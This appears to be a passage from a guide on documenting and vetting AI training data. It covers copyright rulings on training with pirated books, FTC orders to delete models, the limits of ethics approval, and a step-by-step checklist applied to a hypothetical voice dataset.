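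In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was *fair use*, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each copy and only changed its format. But he ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. He added that buying a book later would not excuse pirating it earlier, though it might reduce the damages.

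Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not license future training.

A usable record would have named the sellers and the download sites, because listing the source as "books" would have hidden the difference between the scanned copies and the pirated ones.

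Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different approach in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which also involved books downloaded from pirate libraries. He judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and ruled for Meta on that claim, mainly because the thirteen authors who sued had not produced good evidence of harm to the market for their books. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them. The plaintiffs asked in 2026 for permission to appeal and pointed to the differing rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Until a higher court settles the question, a company with pirated books in its training data can't count on Chhabria's more lenient approach.

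Proof of payment is not always enough to show compliance either, because it also matters where the seller got the material. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, decided in February 2025, Ross had asked to license material from the legal database Westlaw, and its owner had refused. Ross then bought legal memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. The court rejected Ross's fair use defence, chiefly because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. Ross appealed.

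Courts may also test whether a list of sources is complete. In another copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful" (Law360, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*).

### Orders to delete models

The Bartz settlement did not require Anthropic to delete or change its models, but in privacy cases the US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models built on data they obtained improperly.

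The best-known example is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. From 2018 it asked users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the European Union whether to turn it on. Everyone else had it on by default and could not turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses, and it kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts.

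Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face data of users who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. The statement "users opted in" would have been true in three US states and the EU but false elsewhere. A consent entry that listed the places, dates and default setting would have shown this difference.

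In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that WW had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

These were settlements, so they don't establish how a court would rule if a company fought such an order. But the threat of one is serious for anyone whose product depends on the model. A developer can limit the damage by recording which version of each dataset went into which model. If a source turns out to have been improperly collected, the developer can then identify the affected models instead of suspecting all of them.

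### What ethics approval establishes

Many collection records cite approval from a research ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board. The committee approves a research plan after reading it and judging the risks acceptable, so approval doesn't show that the researchers kept to the plan. The researchers who built DukeMTMC, for example, broke their board's guidelines.

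Approval also doesn't cover what later users do with the data. Under US federal rules, committees should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings when they assess a study's risks. A committee could therefore approve a study of how people walk without considering that a company might later use the footage to identify protesters.

A *waiver* is permission to do research without asking people for consent. Under the US rules, a committee can grant one if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare. A waiver is often reasonable for a study of thousands of old medical records, but the consent entry should begin with "no", followed by the waiver and the reasons for it.

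An "exempt" decision from ethics review is weak evidence that a dataset was collected ethically. US rules exempt much research on publicly available information from full review, so a letter that calls a scraped dataset exempt may mean only that someone confirmed it was public. A missing review doesn't by itself show wrongdoing, because many companies have no legal duty to consult a committee. The record should name the committee and give the date, reference number, type of decision and any conditions. A user can then ask whether the committee considered a use like the one planned.

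### Why lawful collection may still wrong people

A collector can follow every rule and still treat people in a way they would have refused if asked. The law often sets a minimum standard, and it tends to protect individuals better than groups.

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe with a high rate of diabetes. The participants understood that the study was about diabetes, but the consent form was worded more broadly. Other researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university settled for $700,000 and returned the remaining samples. No court decided whether the form legally covered the later studies. Even if it did, the participants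 had good reason to feel deceived, and removing their names would not have protected the tribe from conclusions about its mental health or origins.

An AI dataset of openly licensed recordings in a minority language could help its speakers get working subtitles, or help a government monitor their phone calls. The licence and the consent form would be the same in both cases, so the ethical judgement has to consider how the data is used as well as how it was collected.

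A model trained only on recordings with individual consent may work badly for the people left out. That is a reason to ask them, or a group that represents them, for consent, but a much weaker reason to use their recordings without asking when asking is possible.

A useful test is for a developer to draft a short message telling the people in the data exactly what the product does. If the developer would be embarrassed to send it, there is a problem that no licence can fix.

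### Deciding whether to use a dataset

A prospective user can work through these steps separately for each part of a dataset, then decide whether to use that part, use it with limits, ask the upstream source about it, or reject it.

1. Write down the planned use: what the model will do, where, for whom, and whether you will share the data. The later answers all depend on this.
2. Look for a serious fault in how anyone acquired the data, such as piracy, a broken promise to the people in it, or a withdrawal by its creators. If you find one, reject the data.
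3. Check that the record names the collecting party and the method. If it doesn't, ask upstream and set a deadline. If nobody answers and you can't trace the data yourself, reject it.
4. Compare the planned use with the licence, the contract and the consent form. If they allow only some of it, use the data within those limits. If they forbid it, reject the data or ask whoever can grant permission.
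5. If the people in the data did not consent to your use, establish your own legal basis and check for current opt-outs. If you have no legal basis, reject the data.
6. Consider who could be harmed or would object, even if the use is lawful. Narrow the use if that solves the problem, and reject the data if it doesn't.
7. Check that you have the facts you will need for your own disclosures. Ask upstream for any that are missing while someone still remembers them.
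8. Record the decision, its date, the dataset version and anything that would make you reconsider, such as a new release.

Some datasets can be judged in only a few of these steps. The stroke images that Kaggle removed fail at step 3, because nobody could trace the faces to a clinic. Sony's FHIBE reaches step 4 and is rated "use with limits", because its terms allow a developer to test a model for bias but not to train one. An auditor may have good reason to hold data that a developer should reject, as Hong and colleagues did when they examined CommonPool for personal documents.

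Judging Larkfield Voices takes longer. Suppose a German company wants to train software that transcribes job interviews and helps employers rank the candidates. The software would probably be a high-risk system under the AI Act.

Part A is rated "use with limits". The speakers agreed to commercial speech recognition, so the company can train the transcription component on their clips. It should not use them to train the component that ranks candidates, because the speakers did not agree to that. The company also has to check whether the consent form names it and, if not, establish its own legal basis.

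Larkfield's contract rules out commercial use of Part B, so the company has to reject those clips or ask Calder Audio for a licence. It should ask for the speakers' release at the same time, because with only the licence, it would know no more about their consent than Larkfield does.

The podcast speakers in Part C never consented, so the company would have to show that it needs their voices. If the transcription works well enough without those 2,000 clips, the company can't show that need and should leave them out.
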